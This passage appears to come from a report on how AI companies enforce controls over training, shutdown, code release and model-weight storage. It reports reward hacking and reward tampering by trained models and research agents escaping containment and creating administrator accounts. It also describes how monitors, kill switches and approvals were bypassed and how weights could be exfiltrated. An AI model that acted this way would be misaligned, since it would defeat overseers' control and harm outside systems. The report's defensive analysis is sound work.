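Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 samples miss it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But the earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. At that rate, 100 samples would find it at most 1% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. Redwood's other suggestion, which scales better, is to have a program change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and compute the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code has access to the chain of thought when it should not.

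OpenAI also accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader, a model that scores attempts, covered 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the problem by running a new automatic detector over past training. Redwood found OpenAI's evidence of little harm fairly persuasive, though it noted that a small effect on rare but important statements, such as a model mentioning a bad goal, could not be ruled out. Scanning old runs is monitoring, but the detector could be part of an enforcement point if it were run on each environment before training.

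In April 2026, Anthropic added an enforcement point for the RL environments used in its training runs. Its teams had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flagged environments were waiting for human decisions. Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and overhauled the underlying software. Rewards and environments now have to conform to an agreed specification, and the company added technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Repaired environments also had to be certified again before entering another training run, and any environment without a certificate was supposed to be kept out.

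The certificate's value depends on the fault. Engineers can build the software so that reward code never receives the chain of thought. It is much harder to determine whether a capable model will find a way to cheat on a task, and doing so relies on classifiers and human judgment. Anthropic reports that in some cases automated monitors correctly flagged an environment but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Other flawed environments went undetected. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but as long as a reviewer can dismiss one, the reviewer's attention and workload are part of the trusted computing base.

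When a faulty environment does get through, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint, but only if someone notices the resulting behavior. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. This is one of the few places in the pipeline where an owner can largely undo a failure, since the bad weights had not left the company.

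Anthropic also tested what happens without the filter by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks, including tampering with its own reward. No other model Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree, including the same model before this training. Because the training used an unusually high concentration of hackable environments, the result does not show what a few would do, but it suggests that certifying environments matters for safety.

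### Ordering a run to stop

A shutdown can be incomplete even when staff believe they have stopped everything. In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop a whole family of research models after agents running on one of them broke out of a security test and into another company's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 20 the company blocked the test from running. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the model family and locked down the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, including models derived from it. On July 29 staff found another checkpoint from the family with a small amount of traffic and shut it down too.

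The order had reached only the copies that people knew about, another case of an incomplete inventory. Ending the processes was also not enough, because anyone who can load the same weights can start them again. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It is also developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

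Someone must also have the authority to order a run stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team observed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July. The company's new rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

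OpenAI also gave staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority monitoring alert is false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes an automatic pause if they cannot. OpenAI says only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", which would mean the run continues unless a person acts. The company's technical report on the July incident, published in late August, mentions work on a stricter, fail-closed arrangement, in which the system would terminate an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond.

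On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI research model reached the outside world from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown, the only enforcement point in this sequence, failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

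OpenAI described its newer safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on them, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research workloads now stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A shutdown mechanism this fast would have removed most of the delay in September, but the alert and its acknowledgment, which took up to 18 minutes, would still have come before the order.

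### Pausing on purpose

Both companies also stopped training that, as far as they knew, had not gone wrong. In the summer, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned RL run on hold, and decided workload by workload what could resume. Anthropic's narrower pause covered higher-risk environments for unreleased models and lasted several weeks, while the company built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape an environment before the action runs. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company said it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

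Pausing by environment lets the rest of the training continue, which makes a pause less disruptive and perhaps easier to order. It depends on the company having correctly sorted its environments by risk. OpenAI's second pause, in late September, was broader and covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company would not resume training the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run instead. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the resumption to October.

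The people who run the companies made these decisions and could have decided otherwise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, which would make pacing somewhat more predictable. A scheduler could block a run from starting or resuming without an approved document, but it could not check whether the document's argument is sound.

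### Who the launch check can hold back

A launch check can be hard for an outside attacker to bypass. The attacker needs the company's chips, and a cluster that requires identification on every route to them leaves no obvious way around the check, unlike the exposed Ray clusters. However, an attacker who already has the weights can avoid the company's scheduler by fine-tuning them on rented hardware. How well the check resists tampering depends on who holds administrator accounts. The check is hard to verify in every case because, although an admission rule may fit on a page, the cluster manager that applies it can run to more than a million lines of code.

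Employees are harder to constrain. They submit jobs legitimately every day, and a running job can often load code, data or environments that were not in the file the check approved. Employees can bypass a requirement to use certified environments unless the training program itself rejects uncertified ones, including those in an engineer's own folder. Some employees also maintain the scheduler and can edit its rules unless a second person must approve the change.

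A company's leaders don't need to bypass the launch check, because they set the quotas and can lift a pause the same day they order it. In OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but leadership makes the final decision. Requiring a certificate or a safety document does not make the launch check tamper-proof against leaders who can waive the requirement.

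A launch check has to treat the model as a possible adversary, even though a model in training does not normally submit jobs. In July, OpenAI's responders terminated six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A launch check that trusts every administrator account is not tamper-proof against a model that can create one. The model can also affect its own training without touching the scheduler, by finding a cheat that the reward code accepts. This happens inside a job that the launch check has already approved.

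## Code review, builds and release approval

A launch check decides whether a training job may run, but engineers keep changing the code it runs. They edit the training program, update the libraries it imports and adjust the launch check's own settings. They also change the gateway, the safety classifiers and the written instructions a deployed model receives. Software companies already have a process for controlling such changes, and several systems in that process can block a change. Whether the block is effective depends on who can override it and whether the next system accepts changes that skipped it.

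### The path of a change

Suppose an engineer wants a safety classifier to block answers that score above 0.95 instead of 0.9. The setting is in a repository, a store that keeps every version of every file, on a hosting service such as GitHub. The engineer edits a separate copy and proposes merging the edit into the main version. A colleague reads and approves it, and the continuous integration (CI) system runs the tests. After the merge, CI builds the package, the file that other machines will install. A signing service computes a digital signature from the package and a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect a later alteration. CI then uploads the package to a registry, a server that distributes software (PyPI is the public one for Python). The serving machines or a customer's machines then install the new version.

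| Step | What can refuse | Who can usually override it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The repository host, which blocks the merge until the required people approve | Repository administrators and the organization's owner |
| Tests | The repository host, if a failed test blocks the merge | The same people, and anyone who can edit the tests |
| Build | The build service, which can reject source from outside the main version | Whoever maintains the build settings |
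| Signature | The signing service, which can withhold a signature from anything the build service did not make | Anyone who holds the key or can run the signing job |
| Publication | The registry, which rejects uploads without a valid credential | Anyone with a credential that can publish |
| Installation | The installing machine, which can reject unexpected versions or bad signatures | Whoever administers that machine |

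A failed test blocks a merge only if the repository host requires that test to pass. Without this requirement, security scans can run on every change for years without being able to block any of them.

The owner of the organization's account on the hosting service can usually lift the review and test requirements, edit the build, and run jobs that sign and publish. The first five refusals can therefore all depend on one account. But if a customer owns the machine where the software is installed, nobody at the software company can override a refusal to install it. The customer has to set up that refusal, however. Python's standard installer, for example, takes the newest version the registry offers unless someone has configured it otherwise.

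### What a signature vouches for

Packages are reviewed and tested before they reach the machine that installs them, so that machine can only check evidence about the review and tests, usually provenance attestations. Three open-source projects provide most of the tooling for this.

With in-toto, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps from source to package and who may perform each one. The person or machine that performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, each identified by a cryptographic fingerprint called a hash. The verifier checks that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. If someone swaps the package between testing and publication, the hashes no longer match.

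SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build's record should contain and grades how far to trust it. The build service signs a statement listing the source, parameters and dependencies it used and what it produced. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes the original four levels, the highest of which requires a sealed-off build and review by two people. Version 1.0, released in 2023, has three build levels and no review requirement, so a package can earn the top build level even if only its author has read the code.

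Sigstore limits how long a thief can use a stolen signing key by tying the key to a certificate that soon expires. A publisher, often a CI job, gets the certificate by proving its identity through a login provider. It then signs the package, and Sigstore records the event in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The verifier checks the signature, the log entry and the identity on the certificate. The identity check is easy to leave out, but without it the verifier accepts a package signed by anyone with a Sigstore certificate.

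An attestation does not show that the code is harmless. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) sets out a rule that limits what an attestation can establish. Each source of evidence has a profile of the properties it is competent to attest to, and the verifier trusts only claims within that profile. A testing tool can establish that the tests passed, but if its report also claims that a manager approved the release, the strict version of the rule rejects the whole report. Koch also lists ways that genuine evidence can mislead, such as a correct test result attached to the wrong version of the code, or a signed approval that refers to an earlier policy.

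Attackers may also alter software before it is signed. In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had altered its Orion product inside the build system. The updates had a valid signature because the company signed whatever the build produced, and reviewing the source would not have revealed the problem. One defense is a reproducible build, in which someone else independently builds the same source and compares the hashes.

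That defense does not work for model weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, because repeating the training gives a slightly different file. A matching hash shows that a checkpoint is the one somebody signed, but not that it came from the training described in the attestation. A model may also descend from several others, through merging or training on their outputs, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent that ancestry.

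Evidence about software protects a machine only if the machine checks it. McCann compared eight software distribution systems, including PyPI, and found none that combines mandatory publisher signatures, a cryptographic identity for the registry, a mandatory second signature by the registry, and enforcement on the installing machine. The comparison favors McCann's own proposed system, which has all four, but enforcement on the installing machine is a real gap.

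### Gates that read the evidence

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate that every outside model, dataset and software package must pass before a company trains with it or deploys it. Anthropic's certificates for training environments apply a similar idea to material made in-house.

The gate receives the artifact with two bundles of signed claims. The training claims describe how it was made, including the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the main training settings and the hashes of the resulting files. The release claims cover how to use it safely. They state the file format, whether the artifact contains code, what scanners found, which tests it passed, and which permissions it needs, such as network access. Each bundle refers to the artifact by its hash, so nobody can reuse the claims for a different file.

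The gate first checks the file format, because some model files can run code on the machine that opens them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite about a hundred malicious models of this kind that researchers found on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. The gate then verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the packages and files. If the company has tools that monitor running software, the gate can also use their findings. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records why.

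Tan and colleagues consider a team that downloads a checkpoint with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging it in a safe format or supplying provenance. If the company opens the file in an isolated environment and the file tries to connect to the internet, the gate can change the quarantine to a block.

Quarantine is a reasonable response to missing evidence, but evidence will often be missing while so few publishers sign anything, and a reviewer with a queue must then make the decision. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often staff grant exceptions and how often the gate stops harmless artifacts, but their paper is a proposal without results. They plan to measure coverage by counting the steps of a threat at which at least one policy fires, which is a weaker measure than counting the threats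 the gate stops. They assume that the surrounding system can enforce the gate's policies, and they acknowledge that scanning cannot reliably find a backdoor trained into the weights.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a stricter gate for releasing a finished model. Everything that the decision depends on goes into one signed file, the release manifest. It contains a hash covering the model, its prompt, its tools and its routing, along with the measured risk in six areas, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm. Next to each measured risk q is the highest acceptable value β. The manifest also records whether access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are ready, lists any unresolved problems, and has an expiry date. The model is eligible for release only if

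- the signature is valid and the manifest has not expired,
- the list of blocking problems is empty,
- all five readiness items are true, and
- q ≤ β in every one of the six areas.

Two independent approvers, one for security and one for safety, sign the manifest's hash. If any condition fails, the model stays offline rather than going into quarantine. Any material change to a released model makes it ineligible until both approvers sign again. The rule is short enough to verify easily, and Eslamimehr used a model checker to confirm that no release becomes active without its prerequisites in an eight-state model of the release process. The signing and approval services have been specified but not built.

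Eslamimehr proves that tightening any condition can never make an ineligible model eligible. Loosening a condition can let such a model through. For example, the gate blocks a model with a measured cyber risk of 0.12 when the limit is 0.10, but the same code accepts it if someone raises the limit to 0.15. The limits and measurements are numbers in a manifest file, so whoever can edit that file and get it signed controls the gate. An edited manifest no longer matches the hash that the two approvers signed, so they must sign again. This protects the gate if both approvers notice the new number and are willing to refuse. Eslamimehr's threat model excludes deception of authorized people, and the gate also cannot detect whether an impatient chief executive is pressuring them to sign.

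Koch's remedy is to freeze the requirements and the policy once verification starts. A team may propose looser criteria for future releases but cannot apply them to the one being verified. The accepted policy is also stored where the people submitting the change cannot edit it. Whoever administers that location can still change a limit, but doing so takes a separate decision with its own record.

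### A prompt that skipped review

A deployed model's system prompt is also a file someone can edit. Changing it requires no training and often no build, and it can alter millions of answers within minutes.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's code review process for prompt changes. Three months earlier, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had said that an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

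xAI had a review process, so the failure was of the first criterion. The bot ran on a prompt that had not been through review, which means the serving system did not require evidence of review before using it. xAI promised additional measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the promise to prevent unreviewed changes describes an enforcement point. Publication lets outsiders read the prompt and object to it, but it does not show them that the published prompt is the one in use.

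### A scanner within reach of the publishing keys

LiteLLM is an open-source library that companies use as an AI gateway, to send requests to many models through one interface. It has over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing tool. LiteLLM's CI checked for security problems with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security.

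On March 19, 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials published malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua Security (2026) traced this to a misconfiguration in the project's automation that had exposed a privileged access token in late February. The Trivy team had disclosed that incident on March 1. On March 24, two altered versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI with code that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the compromise came from Trivy. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a notice to a security mailing list the next day, also qualifies the link to Trivy with "apparently".

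According to the maintainers, initial evidence suggested that the attacker had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, outside the official release workflow. The public source code contained nothing malicious. Review, tests and the build could all have worked perfectly without stopping the attack, because PyPI required only a valid credential and did not require releases to come from the workflow. The machines that installed the packages did not reject them either. A CI check can be bypassed unless the receiving system rejects whatever has not passed it.

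LiteLLM's maintainers had added the scanner to make releases safer, but it ran where it could access publishing credentials, which it did not need for scanning. Adding a tool with such access expands the trusted computing base, because the tool then has to be as trustworthy as the release process itself.

PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were unaffected. That image pins each dependency to an exact version, so a newer release on PyPI could not enter it automatically.

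LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, stopped releasing until March 30, and moved to a new pipeline with isolated environments and a more separate release stage. The maintainers also compared 20 earlier versions on PyPI with the corresponding source code and found them clean. LiteLLM says an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that result. The same comparison before installation would have exposed the two bad versions. Aqua Security said it would move away from long-lived tokens.

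A project can go further by making the workflow the only way to publish. PyPI supports this through trusted publishing, which verifies the identity of a named CI workflow and gives it a short-lived credential. If the maintainers also delete their long-lived tokens, a stolen laptop contains no publishing token. This closes the route used in March as long as nobody creates a new token, but it also makes the workflow a more valuable target for attackers.

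### An owner who could lift the restrictions

Seven months later, on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious version. This time, LiteLLM said, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, so it would have passed a customer's check for a valid LiteLLM signature.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the incident to a key that the company had accidentally made public in May. Staff noticed at the time and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The key belonged to an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes. Proposing a change requires few rights, but the tool held a credential with all the rights of the GitHub organization's owner.

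Changes to the release repository had to pass strict approval rules, which at first blocked the intruder's change. But the rules were not tamper-proof, because the owner's rights were enough to disable them.

LiteLLM's release approval was also weaker than usual that week. Normally one authorized engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approves it. LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve releases so that it could ship fixes more often. Requiring two people protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but the intruder had two engineers' credentials. Jensen and Wang add that someone with the owner's rights could have removed the device requirement anyway. The device could have constrained the owner only if a system outside the owner's control, such as the registry or the customer's machine, had also required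 its approval.

LiteLLM noticed the release a little over an hour after publication and had PyPI freeze it within about another half hour. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Wiz, users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times by then. LiteLLM removed nearly everyone from its GitHub organization and began revoking every credential it had. In November it switched from a stored signing key to Sigstore's short-lived certificates. This leaves no signing key to steal, but it would probably not have prevented the October release, because the pipeline signed that release without anyone needing to steal the key.

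### Emergency fixes and override rights

LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule because customers were waiting for fixes, and a rule that requires one device in one office slows every release. Strict installation rules can also delay fixes. The exact version numbers that protected users of the container image in March would also block an urgent security fix until somebody updated them. A company that can't deploy a fix quickly remains exposed to a known vulnerability, so most companies will keep some way to skip the normal process.

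Koch would limit these exceptions to an exact change and a fixed period, and have the system recheck that they are still valid just before the merge or deployment. LiteLLM's relaxed rule was temporary, but it applied to every release in that period. An exception for one named fix would not have covered the malicious version.

Many emergencies do not require publishing anything new. In Eslamimehr's design, the automatic controller can disable tools, restrict service or restore a previously approved version without fresh approval, but it can't approve a release or change a limit. The power to withdraw software should be easier to get than the power to publish it, as LiteLLM's October timeline suggests. The container images stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because the team had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

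Removing the override is hard because someone has to be able to restore access when an administrator leaves or loses a password, and that person can usually change the rules as well. Splitting the role between two people helps against theft and one person's bad judgment, but it requires both to be reachable at any hour.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

AI agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. Koch describes the bottleneck as the gap between producing code and producing a change fit for use, with review, testing and security checks still limiting the pace. For example, if an engineer's agents proposed 30 changes a day and each needed 20 minutes of careful reading, they would create ten hours of review work daily. If review stays mandatory, either the changes wait or reviewers start approving changes they haven't read. The repository host checks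 only that an approval exists, so it doesn't detect unread approvals.

AI models can review code without getting tired, and they may well find bugs that a hurried person misses. But an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as an AI author, much as similar guard models can fail together. Koch notes that giving an AI reviewer a fresh context can reduce confirmation bias but does not make the reviewer organizationally independent.

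Eslamimehr's bound for layered detectors also applies to reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous changes and their misses are independent, both will miss the same dangerous change 0.25% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of a common fault that makes both fail together, the bound on joint misses rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%, which is nine times as high. Adding more reviewers with the same fault cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 2%.

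People can still read the small part of the code that controls the rest, such as the review rules, the build and release settings, the gate's limits and the system prompts. These files are short and change less often than product code, so it is realistic to require careful human approval for each change, even when agents write nearly everything else. This is close to Anderson's requirement for a mechanism small enough to examine completely.

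AI systems' dependencies already contained too much code to review before agents began adding to it. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects, which depend on 11,508 packages. The code comes to about 392 million lines, roughly 25 times the size of the Linux kernel that Zhang and colleagues searched for missing checks. A company can pin the versions of those packages and verify who built them. It also has to limit what the packages can access when they run, because nobody there will ever review most of them.

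## Storing and releasing model weights

A trained model is one very large file, and every way of running the model starts with reading that file. An AI company's code, by contrast, comes from thousands of packages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, contrasts weights with a company's technical know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, and which an employee can sometimes give away in a brief conversation. A company can restrict access to a file much more easily.

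More routes to the model pass through the weight store than through any other point, as in the earlier example of customers, cloud partners, researchers and evaluators. It is also the last point the company controls, because once a copy is on someone else's disk, the company cannot delete it or apply its gateway, classifiers and logs to it. A thief has no reputation or customers to lose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

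### Who can read the file

An account with standing access can reach the weights at any time, even when its owner doesn't need them. If 300 employees have standing access, a thief can use any of their accounts at any hour. If employees instead receive access for two hours when a task requires it, most stolen passwords won't give a thief access unless the thief can also get a request approved. In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it gave no figures.

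Automated accounts are harder to remove. Serving machines must load the weights whenever they restart, including at night, so some program must be able to read the file without human approval. That program is part of the store's trusted computing base.

The store can require two people to approve rarer actions, such as copying a model to a new location. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires this for sensitive operations on a company's most capable models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two approvers must have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. The standard is a draft from a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, and it describes what it would take to protect against the most capable governments.

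The draft allows two ways to enforce the rule. The first is a workflow, software that counts approvals before it releases the file. An administrator who can edit the workflow can skip the count, much as the intruder at LiteLLM could use the owner's rights to switch off the approval rules. The second is to split the key that decrypts the weights between two employees. For a 256-bit key K, the system generates a random 256-bit string R and gives it to one employee. The other gets K ⊕ R, which is K with a bit flipped wherever R has a 1. Either piece alone rules out no possible key, but combining them gives (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K.

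An administrator can't bypass a split key by editing a rule, because neither employee has a usable key until both act. Once they do, the complete key exists on some machine, which must then be trustworthy. The two employees can also collude, and the US government's catalog of security controls, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating the approvers to make this less likely.

All of these checks depend on knowing who is making the request. A hardware security key is a small device that proves its owner's identity at login without revealing the secret stored inside it, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes such keys in a set of safeguards based on what AI developers have made public, along with multi-party access and limits on outgoing traffic.

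### What encryption adds

Encrypting the weights lets a company control access to the key instead of to every file. This helps with stray checkpoints, which make it hard to list every route to the weights. If the training program encrypts every checkpoint as it writes it, a copy forgotten on an old disk is useless to anyone without the key. The company still has to keep track of its keys, but there are far fewer keys than files, and it can keep them in hardware designed to use a key without releasing it.

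This protection ends when the chips use the weights, because ordinary computation requires readable weights in memory, where someone who controls the machine may be able to reach them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for AI chips that decrypt the weights only internally and keep the keys where the host computer can't read them. Current products fall short. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's main processor, and chipmakers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

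Demand for better hardware is strong. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Among AI security priorities, the experts ranked protecting weights and other sensitive components while they are in use fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither will come quickly. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip security features take years to develop and that companies have to involve chipmakers early in the design process.

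### How much can leave, and how fast

Even an authorized program should be limited in where it can send the weights. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a machine can connect only to destinations that someone has allowed. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a network. A tool that needs a new connection stops working until its owner asks for an exception.

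Exceptions accumulate, and someone has to be responsible for the list of them. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name the components that enforce access rules and other restrictions but do not specify who writes the rules. The companies may well have people who do this but not say so. If they don't, nobody is checking the combined effect of the exceptions, because code reviewers judge each change separately.

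A list of destinations also can't close every connection, because a model is useless if its answers can't get out. But answers are small and the weights are huge, so a company can limit the volume of outgoing data. The shortest time in which a file of size S can leave through a connection with a maximum rate B is

T = S / B.

The transfer time T for a one-terabyte file (10^12 bytes) is 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second and a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, at 1 megabyte per second.

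The limit is useful if T is longer than the company needs to notice a transfer and stop it. A company that might take three days would have to keep B below about 3.9 megabytes per second for this file. OpenAI's escaped training run in September did not involve stolen weights, but it is an example of a real response time, with almost three hours between the escape and the manual shutdown. In that time, a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second would have carried about 10 gigabytes, or 1% of the file. The faster connection would have carried the whole file before the first alert.

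Thiergart and colleagues use such a limit as the "hard cap" in case every other defense fails. In their design, the systems that read the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a separate network inside a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Only tested and signed code runs there, and engineers can't program in it interactively. When a model writes code for a research experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclave.

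A hardware rate limiter may come closer to Anderson's three criteria than any other control in the pipeline. It is non-bypassable if every connection out of the enclave passes through one and the company counts the total across connections, because four connections at 1 megabyte per second each would cut the 11.6 days to 2.9. It can be tamper-proof against people who work remotely if changing the limit requires physical access to the device. It is also simple enough to verify, because it only counts bytes without interpreting them.

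But a rate limit only slows a theft down. If nobody notices the transfer, the thief has the whole file after 11.6 days. A cap on total volume wouldn't fix this, because legitimate traffic at the permitted rate also adds up to a terabyte in that time. The limit makes detection manageable when it would otherwise be almost impossible, but people or monitoring software still have to detect the transfer.

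The limit must also be high enough for the model's normal output. At about six bytes per English word, 1 megabyte per second carries roughly 170,000 words per second, which is plenty for a research group. A public service answering 100,000 customers at once, at 50 words per second each, would need about 30 megabytes per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in just over nine hours. The draft covers models that a company uses internally, and it acknowledges that the approach fails if the necessary output is not much smaller than the model. It suggests reducing the output by summarizing results inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from its answers.

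Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that train one model in several buildings at once exchange large amounts of data between the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule and list this as an open question.

### Security levels and where companies stand

A company can have all of these controls and still not know which attackers they would stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels according to the attackers a company could withstand. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

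According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, level 1 protects against amateurs and level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 5 is for a company that is a priority target of a national government. Thiergart and colleagues describe the level 5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The talk also mentions that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where controls at the central store would not apply.

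The newest assessment became public on December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

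That objection matters more for the exact level, which is hard to judge from outside, than for the main finding, which is similar to what Anthropic had said itself. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 inadequate. Its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that use previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic believes that every leading developer, itself included, still falls short of that level of protection.

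*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic set for its more dangerous models. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it covers government programs only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The paper criticizes Anthropic for not attaching a quantitative threshold to its security measures. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has met its standard.

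Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Thiergart and colleagues, however, doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough to withstand a government's recruiters, and they leave open whether the state has to help.

### Hardening, and working without a network

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using so many autonomous agents that its older access controls no longer fit. Anthropic reduced accounts, blocked outbound traffic, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired old shared services that many systems could reach.

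For this effort, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training for a time, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a further target of achieving "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October the company added the physical security of its data centers to this goal because it is building more of its own. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check the list.

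The roadmap also covers a more radical option, an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network and so gives an attacker on the internet no direct route in. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that after early discussions it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of the project from mid-May to the end of September and moved the staff to more ordinary hardening.

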